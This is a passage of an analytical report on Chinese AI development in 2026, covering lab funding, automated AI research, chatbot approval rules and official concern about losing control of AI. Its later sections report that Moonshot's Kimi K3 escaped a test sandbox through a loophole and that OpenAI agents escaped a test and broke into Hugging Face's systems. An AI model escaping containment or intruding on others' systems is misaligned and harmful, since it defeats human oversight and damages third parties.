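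That argument is out of date for the companies. By July 2026, DeepSeek was seeking money at a valuation of about $71 billion, and Moonshot had raised $7.5 billion within the year. 虎嗅网 reports that Liang hopes to spend DeepSeek's new money within six months, and that DeepSeek and Zhipu are each building gigawatt-scale data centres. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot together had annual revenue of about $2 billion, compared with over $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Relative to their revenue, the Chinese laboratories are raising money at least as boldly as the American ones.

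Their leaders blame the shortage of computing power. Liang told investors that limited resources had kept DeepSeek's largest model smaller than he thought it should be. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 marks out of 100 and named limited computing power as the main reason. Both men sell models, so they have an incentive to blame a shortage of chips rather than a shortage of ideas. But the prices that Chinese companies pay for smuggled Nvidia servers suggest that the chip shortage is real.

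A laboratory's total spending depends on its resources as well as on how much it wants AGI, so the way it divides its chips can be a better guide to its aims. Suppose a rich laboratory uses 30% of its 100,000 chips to develop its next model, while a poor one uses 70% of its 10,000. The rich laboratory puts more chips into development, 30,000 against 7,000, but the poor one is sacrificing more of its current business. How companies use additional chips would be even better evidence. A company that wants AGI should put a large part of any new supply into research and training, while one that mainly wants customers should use it to serve them.

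Evidence of this kind is scarce. Zhipu has put more than 100,000 Chinese chips into one system, about the number the sceptic said nobody in China was assembling, but it uses them to serve customers. It may have had little choice, because Chinese chips are better at running finished models than at training new ones. Washington's offer of more chips was a partial test of the government's aims. Beijing accepted only some of them, so a shortage of chips cannot be the whole reason it has no large AGI project.

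### AI that helps to build AI

Qian observed in early 2026 that Chinese laboratories were automating parts of AI research but did not call it recursive self-improvement. By the autumn, they were using the term. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's models, had already told policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum in March that "self-evolution" would be the year's biggest trend in AI. In September, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie wrote that his company was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed. By November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

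In the smallest loop of recursive self-improvement, a model improves the system it runs on. Zhipu had two weeks to get a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, working for customers on its Chinese chips, which had little memory, slow links and immature software. It gave part of the job to an agent based on a related model. An agent can't locate a fault just from a report that the system has become 20% slower, so the engineers built tools to check whether a calculation was correct, show where the time was going and compare possible fixes. With these, the agent found a software lock that kept data transfers from running alongside other work. Fixing it cut the time lost to transfers from over 30% to under 1%, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

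The whole effort made the system about three times as fast. Reports differ on how much of this the agent did. 雷峰网 credits it with building the service from scratch, while 华尔街见闻's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* describes it as working alongside engineers. Tang said that people still set the goals and reviewed every risky change. The work made the service cheaper without making the model smarter, though cheaper computing also leaves more for research.

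Other laboratories have automated different parts of the work. AI agents learn by trying tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated copies of a working computer environment. Engineers used to build these by hand, but DeepSeek and Tsinghua have a system that can produce about three million a day. At Moonshot, an agent monitors training runs, and when one goes wrong, it chooses from 26 past recovery plans and returns the run to an earlier point. ModelBest, a smaller company, says its AI wrote model-training software that matched Nvidia's in eight hours and beat it within two and a half days. The company estimates that three to five top engineers would have needed at least six months.

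All this is well short of AI that designs its own successor. In September 2026, 35 researchers from Chinese universities and companies proposed a five-level scale for self-improving AI, and put most leading companies worldwide between the first and second levels. 雷峰网 found no Chinese company that let AI rewrite the underlying model. Companies also have reason to exaggerate. Zhipu's shares rose by 8% on the day of Tang's announcement, and start-ups that mention "self-training" in their business plans reportedly get valuations at least 20% higher. But Zhipu also plans to spend roughly $3 billion on self-improvement, about 60% of a recent 33.5 billion yuan fundraising.

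### Example, pressure or progress

Chinese laboratories may have taken up self-improvement because American companies showed that it was promising, because American restrictions pushed them towards it, or because their own models became good enough to help. The last reason alone would probably have been enough for the basic work, since a company whose model can write good code will use it to write the company's code, whatever the company thinks about AGI. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, and Luo spoke in March. Both statements came before Anthropic's widely read announcement in June that it was getting closer to self-improving AI.

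The American example probably explains more of the open talk and the fundraising. Amodei and Altman had described AI that builds AI as their route to AGI months before Tang did, and Chinese founders now use the same English abbreviation, RSI. American companies have also given them reason to worry about being left behind. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably in large part because of AI's help with research. He argues that if a better model speeds up its owner's research, the company in the lead could also start to improve faster than its followers, who would then find it much harder to catch up.

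American pressure has mainly affected which jobs the AI does. Zhipu's agent spent its two weeks making a model run well on Chinese chips, and ModelBest's AI writes low-level code for Huawei chips. This work would matter much less to companies that could buy Nvidia's chips. Qi thinks the pressure will soon matter more. American companies are blocking distillation while Washington restricts chips, so Chinese laboratories have to rely more on their own methods. But the chip restrictions also hinder that work, because an agent that learns by trial and error needs a great deal of computing power, and a laboratory short of chips can run fewer experiments however many ideas its AI produces.

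Technical progress and imitation of American laboratories explain most of the evidence from 2026 better than American pressure does. If so, easing the restrictions would do little to stop the work, but Chinese laboratories might lose interest if American laboratories got disappointing results from self-improvement.

Amodei and Altman say their companies slowed some internal work in the autumn of 2026, which could provide a rough test of whether Chinese laboratories follow the American lead. If those laboratories soon put less money and fewer chips into AI self-improvement, they were probably following it. If they continue at the same pace, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they are progressing independently or have seen a chance to catch up.

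## Content controls and what they show about Beijing's priorities

China's government makes AI companies show that a chatbot gives acceptable answers about politics before they release it. A government that cared only about speed would not require this, so the controls are evidence that Beijing wants something besides fast progress. How strong that evidence is depends on how much work the controls delay.

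### How a chatbot gets approved

Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a company needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. According to a guide from Guangzhou's city government, the company applies through the CAC's provincial office, which forwards the application to the national office. The CAC publishes a list of approved services. An app that runs on another company's approved model needs only a local registration.

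A national standard in force since November 2025, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks that companies should check for. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", a category that covers subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. The others include discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy.

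The checks start with the training data. The company samples each source before and after collecting from it, and may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the remaining data. To test the model, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's unfiltered answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and updates it every week.

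The standard is also meant to prevent companies from offering a chatbot that refuses every political question, which would be easy to build. Besides at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, the company needs at least 500 that it must not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the filing process, so applicants have good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

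The CAC also runs its own tests. Davies (2024), in *Communist AI?*, relays a Financial Times report that officials were questioning models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others on sensitive political topics and Xi Jinping. Longer extracts in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quote an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who said a CAC team carried out the audit in the company's conference room. The company failed the first time without learning exactly why, asked competitors for advice, and passed the second time. The process took months.

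Finally, companies have to label what their models produce. Since September 2025, they have had to use both a visible notice and a hidden tag in the file.

### Ernie Bot and the rules of 2023

Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT appeared, but let only invited users try it. On 11 April the CAC published draft rules that would have been very hard for any chatbot to meet. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals to soften them, and Singer and Sheehan report that Baidu quietly lobbied for similar changes. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng also name among those whose comments seem to have influenced the final text Xiaomi, four facial recognition companies (SenseTime, Megvii, YITU and CloudWalk), and research institutes tied to the industry ministry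 and other authorities.

The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with Sun and Zeng's description of the final rules.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China, with an exemption for research, development and internal use |
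| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Answers | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must work to make them more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful answers | Filter them, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop, remove and report them, with no three-month deadline |
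| Assessment and filing | All public services | Only services that could influence opinion or mobilize people |
| User profiles | No profiling from what users type | No such ban |
| Penalties | Suspension, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fines specific to these rules |
| Inspections | Describe the training data and algorithms | Explain them, and supply technical and data support |
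| Foreign services | No specific clause | The CAC can have them blocked if they break the rules |

The most important changes removed demands that nobody could meet. Developers train language models on so much internet text that they cannot guarantee all of it is true. Dropping the fines mattered much less, since the maximum was only about $15,000.

The exemption for research may also be a smaller change than it looks. In DigiChina's English translation, the draft covers research and development in general, but the Chinese sentence can also mean research and development for services to the public. On the second reading, the final rules spelled out a limit that the CAC had intended from the start. The final rules made clear that companies and universities could build and use models internally without the CAC's approval.

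The final rules kept the political requirements despite the lobbying. AI content must still uphold socialist core values, and Sun and Zeng think the rules extend this duty to users. However, the CAC had to share control of the rules with six other agencies. The state planning agency signed second, which Singer and Sheehan take to indicate its growing influence over AI policy.

The rules took effect on 15 August, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public at the end of the month, five and a half months after presenting it. Eleven companies had completed their filings by 4 September, which suggests that several products had been ready and waiting for the regulator. Baidu may still have needed some of those months to fix its chatbot or find enough chips.

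### More approvals each year

The number of approved services has grown every year since. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) report cited in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025), and those for 2025 come from *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026). The latest total is in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

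| Year | New filings | Total at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| 2026, to 31 October | 497 | 1,245 |

Another 955 apps that use an approved model had registered locally by the end of October. The CAC has also approved services faster during 2026. It approved 48 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 in September and October, though the Lunar New Year holiday probably accounts for some of the difference.

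These totals show that the process has not stopped Chinese companies from launching AI products in large numbers. They are not enough to tell whether the process has become easier, because the CAC does not publish how many companies apply, how many fail or how long they wait. A rise in applications alone could explain a rise in approvals.

### Four periods since 2017

Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods and think Beijing's controls follow a cycle. When Chinese leaders feel technologically weak, they loosen regulation and use technology for growth, and when they feel strong, they reassert control.

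| Period | How Beijing saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but catching up | Growing by about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead, in important fields | Up 8.4% in 2021 after a slump | A crackdown on technology companies, and the first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
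| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | Weak, with youth unemployment at 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, and delay to a general AI law |
| Since early 2025 | Near the front, after DeepSeek | Still weak | Early signs of tighter control |

In the second period, the government stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. Singer and Sheehan argue that the Party felt free to do this partly because China's lead in facial recognition made it confident that strict rules would not hold AI back.

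Their account fits the main changes in policy, but other explanations fit some of them. The same crackdown destroyed much of China's private tutoring industry, which had nothing to do with confidence in AI. Regulation was light before 2020 partly because there was little to regulate. And the CAC wrote its very strict draft in April 2023, when, by their account, Beijing was loosening control. Singer and Sheehan say the regulators were still acting out of habit. If so, the rules may have changed between April and July as much because other ministries overruled the CAC as because the mood among China's leaders changed.

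Technological confidence is also hard to separate from growth. Singer and Sheehan say the two rose and fell together until 2025, although their figures show steady growth in the first period, when Beijing felt behind and regulated little. That period suggests confidence matters more than growth, but it is only one case. The years since 2025 are a better test, because DeepSeek's success raised Chinese confidence while the economy stayed weak. If confidence drives control, Beijing should have tightened its rules since then.

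### Has Beijing tightened since DeepSeek?

The labelling rules of March 2025 extended an older policy. They came two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, but China's deepfake rules of January 2023 already required labels on synthetic content. Labelling also takes few resources and does not slow the development of better models. Governments without a censorship system want labels too, to protect against fraud.

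Policy has leaned towards promoting AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The AI+ initiative includes agents in its adoption targets, and in July 2026 the city of Beijing issued measures to speed up their development, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). The 2023 rules apply to an agent if a company offers it to the public and it generates content. However, they were designed around content, so they are poorly suited to an agent that makes a payment or deletes a file. In an April 2026 survey of Chinese AI law, the law firm Han Kun described the regulatory system as basically formed. The newest rules it mentions cover conversation with "human-like interactive services", such as AI companions, rather than the actions agents take.

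The clearest new controls are on people and money. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan cited reports that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and had told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees had reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things that could count as state secrets. The authorities had also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

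Singer and Sheehan treat these measures as part of the same cycle, and a state would guard its technology this closely only if it thought the technology was valuable. But unlike the tests on chatbots, these measures are meant to keep knowledge and staff away from rivals, so they look more like a Chinese counterpart to American export controls than like censorship. They might even help DeepSeek in the short run by making its engineers harder to recruit. In the longer run, they could drive away foreign investors and reduce its contact with researchers abroad.

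Models with strong hacking abilities are the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that Beijing tightens controls when it feels strong. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the White House's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos as a "de facto involuntary licensing" system for the most advanced models. In China, Zhipu released GLM 5.2 after Mythos appeared, and Moonshot later released the powerful Kimi K3, both without visible official scrutiny. The filing process might not have caught a dangerous model, because none of the 31 risks in the national standard specifically concerns help with hacking or building weapons. China addresses loss of control in separate frameworks.

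This may be changing. Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models and might bar some future models from public release. Four ChinaTalk staff members disagreed about what would happen when a Chinese company matched Mythos. Two thought a staged release, starting with ministries and trusted companies, was most likely. A third thought an unrestricted release was just as likely, and the fourth expected the state to keep the model secret. The state would tightly control a secret model but could still use it and develop it as fast as it liked.

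Beijing has tightened its control over AI researchers and investors since 2025, but it has added few new obstacles to building or launching models. The weak economy may explain this, as Singer and Sheehan thought it might. Or Chinese leaders may feel less confident than they did in early 2025, now that their companies' founders complain so much about chips. Chatbots may also worry the censors less than they used to. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot's mistake reaches one user, whereas a forbidden post on social media can reach millions.

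### How much speed Beijing gives up

Beijing is clearly willing to accept some delay in AI for the sake of political control. In the spring of 2023, when it had just discovered how far behind ChatGPT its companies were, it still delayed Ernie Bot's release to the Chinese public, and it never dropped the political tests. A government that put winning above everything else would probably have let Baidu release the chatbot and dealt with embarrassing answers later.

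But the controls mainly burden public products. A laboratory can train a model, test it and use it to write code for the next one without applying to the CAC. Even for public services, under the national standard, companies should repeat the safety assessment themselves after an important update, so the longest delay probably comes before a company's first launch. The controls also affect development indirectly, since a late launch brings in less money and fewer users to learn from, and filtering the training data takes work. Still, strict censorship of chatbots is compatible with an all-out effort to build AGI and is weak evidence that China is not making one.

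The loosening of 2023 is better evidence of how China reacts to the United States. Singer and Sheehan attribute it to the weak economy and to fear of falling behind in AI. That fear came mostly from American progress, and the chip controls of October 2022 added to it because nobody yet knew how much damage they would do. Baidu and the other companies would have fought the clauses they could not meet whatever American laboratories were doing. But without ChatGPT, they would have had a weaker argument and the CAC would have had less reason to hurry.

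In Richardson's equation, regulation is part of the drag on Chinese effort (a). The self-driven China from the earlier example settles at an effort of 80 when its drag is 1. If an American breakthrough persuaded Beijing to relax its rules and the drag fell to 0.9, effort would rise to about 89, with China's own ambitions and its direct response to American effort unchanged. An analyst who looked only at budgets and chip purchases might miss this reaction.

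One episode is not enough to show that Beijing would respond the same way again. If it did, another American advance on the scale of ChatGPT would weaken the officials who want stricter rules, and slower American progress would help them. Beijing would probably keep the political tests in either case, because it kept them in 2023, when it had the strongest reason to drop them.

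## Chinese concern about AI risk as a force for restraint

Some of China's best-known computer scientists worry that people could lose control of advanced AI, a concern separate from the political ones behind the content controls that delay chatbots. Since 2024 the fear of losing control has spread to regulators' documents, Xi Jinping's speeches and the Party's main theory journal. It could in principle slow Chinese AI development without any agreement with Washington, but so far it has affected official statements much more than laboratories' work.

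### Who is worried

Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). Yao also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts sign joint warnings about rogue or misused AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who is now at Tsinghua University, was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio.

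The heads of two state-backed laboratories also worry about AI risk, but they have acted on that worry differently. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits his laboratory with one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. He has since said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He has also called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, but his academy produces little safety research.

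Of these positions, only a pause would directly slow Chinese AI development. Zhou's rule would slow development if safety research fell behind and laboratories waited for it to catch up, while Huang's later view would not slow development.

### How a phrase reached Xi

These scientists have unusually good access to the government. Xi has sent Yao a public letter of praise, and Yao's undergraduate programme at Tsinghua has trained many founders of Chinese AI start-ups. Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor who has signed international warnings about AI, advises the State Council. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks on AI with American think tanks.

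The history of one phrase suggests that such people's ideas can reach China's top leaders. In 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that included always keeping AI under human control. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, believes this was the first use of the phrase, which appeared again in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and which Xi used in July 2026. But Xi may have adopted it without sharing the scientists' fears, because a Party leader has his own reasons to like the word "control".

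### Institutions without a brake

The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, debuted at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Its Chinese name, unlike its English one, puts development before safety. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing academy and research institutes under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that, unlike the British and American institutes, it did not seem set up to test advanced models itself. Several of its members do run tests, including some that check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. The association's leaders credibly claim government support, although outsiders don't know its exact relationship to the state.

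Technical research on AI safety in China had clearly increased by 2023. Chinese scientists had written a broad survey of alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. They also developed SALAD-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether a language model would help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. Regulators can use such work to measure a model's risks, but someone still has to decide which results should stop a release.

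Chinese AI companies also made safety promises in 2024. In May, Zhipu was among 16 companies worldwide that signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those limits. In December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour, but not to stop at a fixed level of risk. The domestic promises are therefore easier to keep, and it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken them.

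The government's main documents on the subject are its AI safety governance frameworks, which the CAC oversees. They are guidance and carry no penalties of their own. The table draws on The Straits Times for the first two versions and on Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) for the third.

| Version | What it says about loss of control | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control | First explicit scenario of this kind |
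| September 2025 | AI might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence | Adds preventing loss of control as a principle |
| September 2026 | AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend", and whether it could exceed human control demands vigilance | Describes the acceleration as already visible |

Each version describes the danger as more immediate than the one before. The first says only that the scenario cannot be ruled out, while the third starts from something its drafters think is already happening. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle added in 2025 was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

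### Xi's speeches and the Qiushi article

Xi has expressed more worry about AI in public. On 8 July 2026 he told China's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Nine days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control", and said that governments must keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, in DigiChina's collection of comments on the speech, calls the last remark his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had raised loss of control at a Politburo session in January, but in reference to future technologies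 in general.

Officials use these words in several ways. In the 2010s, "controllable" AI mostly meant technology that China controlled. Sheehan thinks the phrase about human control refers to humanity's control over AI as a whole. But he cautions against reading too much into "emergency response", because China's first technical document on that subject dealt mainly with forbidden content. Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders worry about misaligned AI the way Western safety researchers do. She points to an essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, which seemed to count preserving human judgement and power as part of human control.

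Xi also used the speech to promote open-source AI and to call AI a "rare, historic opportunity". At the Politburo's study session in April 2025, according to CSET, he had likewise stressed both the importance of superiority in AI and the need for new laws and risk monitoring. However, he ended the Shanghai speech with an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which Sheehan tentatively takes as a hint that China would change its approach if the technology changed enough.

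On 16 November the theory journal Qiushi went further. Its *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), signed Qing Yuan, probably a pen name, warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The term usually means AI improving itself at an ever faster rate. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. The post adds that some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and that some may see the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

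The passage is a small part of a long article on global governance, and the remedies are much milder than the diagnosis. Qing Yuan wants countries to share tools for finding software flaws and deepfakes, leave industry room to experiment, and start cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, but does not propose slowing down. Qiushi's website reprinted the passage on 27 November, so editors did not regard it as a mistake.

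Not all Party publications have taken this line. In June, Qiushi's sister journal Red Flag Manuscript published an article by Yang Jianlei, *在廓清认知迷雾中把握人工智能发展的时与势*. Yang describes AI as a tool, blames panic about machines replacing people on ignorance of the technology, and thinks such confusion could lead to strategic misjudgement. The article appeared before Xi's July speeches, so the Party may have changed its line since then, or it may still not have one.

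### Two accounts of the summits

After Trump and Xi's Washington summit in September 2026, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what form the notifications would take.

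The AI channel would help only if both sides answered it, and Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on an existing crisis line during the spy-balloon crisis of 2023. The channel would also be used only after something had gone wrong, so it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

The two governments' accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
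|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Trump said the two presidents had agreed on "some joint guardrails" | Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks |
| Human control | Bessent said humans would stay involved in military decisions that use AI | Xi said AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of the military |
| Name of the technology | The White House said in September that both sides would call it "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |

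The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), uses the words "the two sides agreed" for a general plan to stabilize relations, but presents the sentence on AI as Xi's opinion alone. Trump may have described a friendly conversation as an agreement, or Beijing may have preferred not to publish a commitment before officials had worked out what it meant. Trump was also inconsistent. The day before he spoke of guardrails, he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The "guardrails" are therefore best treated as an intention to keep talking.

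### Has it slowed anything?

If concern about catastrophe were restraining Chinese AI, we would expect it to have led someone to delay a model, enforce a limit or shift funding. No Chinese laboratory is publicly known to have delayed a leading model for fear of losing control of it, though one could have done so without outsiders knowing. In August, testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had used a loophole to get out of its test sandbox, and there is no public sign that regulators acted on this.

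There is no known case of China enforcing a limit on dangerous capabilities. The closest thing to a rule is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. Under them, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines could delay an agent's release to customers, but they cover how agents behave in use, so a laboratory is still free to train a stronger one. Chinese standards allow developers to commission an outside safety assessment but do not require it.

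China may adopt stricter AI rules. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and tighter limits on what companies may publish. In August, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. But the Party set the goal of a system for supervising AI safety in July 2024, and on 1 December 2026 Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial social science academy, was still arguing for its basic parts in a People's Daily article, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*. He called for audits, continuous monitoring and entry requirements for high-risk systems. He opened with Xi's words on human control, which can help an official win support for a proposal but doesn't make it law.

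The reported limits on foreign access to China's best models would be a real restriction. Arcesati could not tell whether they came from concern about safety or from fear that Chinese know-how would leak abroad. If the aim were to prevent leaks, laboratories could keep building stronger models as fast as before.

Chinese AI companies are investing in more powerful AI even where their leaders acknowledge its risks. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that recursive self-improvement creates new risks for human oversight, as Li reports, yet his company plans to invest heavily in it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy", but DeepSeek still treats AGI as its main line of work. Some American executives also warn about the technology they are building.

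Chinese developers can also use safety as a reason to release models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face investigated the attack with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because more restricted American models had been less useful for the job. Eric Xu of Huawei has even used concern about AI as an argument for going faster, suggesting that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" in order to "feel the risks" that Americans talk about.

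### Real concern, diplomacy or a wish to slow the leader

Many of the warnings help Chinese diplomacy. China published its 2026 framework in both Chinese and English, and Xi gave his Shanghai speech to an international audience while promoting a new China-led organization for AI cooperation. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the safety association mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another DigiChina contributor, notes that Chinese leaders have more reason to show they share foreign concerns now that they want to sell advanced models abroad. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

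The warnings also give Beijing a way to criticize Washington. A July commentary on Qiushi's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, presents OpenAI's escaped agents as proof that America's market-led policy pays too little attention to safety. It asks the world's leading AI companies, most of them American, to proceed with caution. But it also insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. If Beijing mainly wanted to slow the United States, the American calls for a slowdown in September were an excellent opportunity, and Chinese officials did not take it. They may have feared that any slowdown would bind China too, but a wish to slow the United States is still the explanation for the warnings with the least support.

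Diplomacy can't explain all the warnings, because some were meant for a domestic audience. Xi was addressing Chinese scientists on 8 July and the Politburo in January. The guidelines on agents govern Chinese companies, and Zhou and Huang have mostly spoken to Chinese audiences. The Party also has an interest in keeping control of any powerful technology. Chinese leaders are therefore probably worried about some form of uncontrolled AI, though perhaps less about extinction than about instability and the loss of their own authority. How much economic growth they would give up to prevent it is unknown, because they have not yet had to choose between the two.

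### What American pressure does to the worried

Dialogue with foreigners has helped this group. Britain invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections, and China signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Singer and colleagues think the summit helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy. The new British and American AI safety institutes also gave Chinese experts a model to copy, and several groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national counterpart. Here China responded to foreign governments by becoming more cautious, at least on paper.

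Official Chinese warnings about AI became more frequent and stronger as American chip controls tightened, which is evidence against the idea that American pressure silenced Chinese advocates of caution. Washington extended the controls only weeks before the Bletchley summit. The Qiushi article came out on the day of the November 2026 chip rule, and Xi spoke to Trump about human control of AI three days later. However, these statements came from the state and its leader, and a professor who wants to oppose a popular national project has much less protection.

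Pressure probably has more effect on what worried people feel able to propose. When an American company asks for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay, a Chinese scientist who supports the first can seem to support the second. It is safer to recommend better tests and stronger safeguards, as most public proposals do. Qing Yuan also blames export controls by unnamed countries for damaging trust and blocking joint work on risk. The complaint is convenient for Beijing, but two governments that suspect each other will find it harder to share details of their most dangerous models.

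The chip controls may also delay Chinese concern about AI risk by keeping Chinese models behind. Lu says that decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when those models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as the gap closed. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, recorded after China had turned away Nvidia's H20 chip, Brian Tse, head of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, described a Chinese AI community less interested in an intelligence explosion than in practical applications. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, the leaders of Chinese laboratories were openly discussing self-improving AI, although few seemed to expect machines far beyond human ability.

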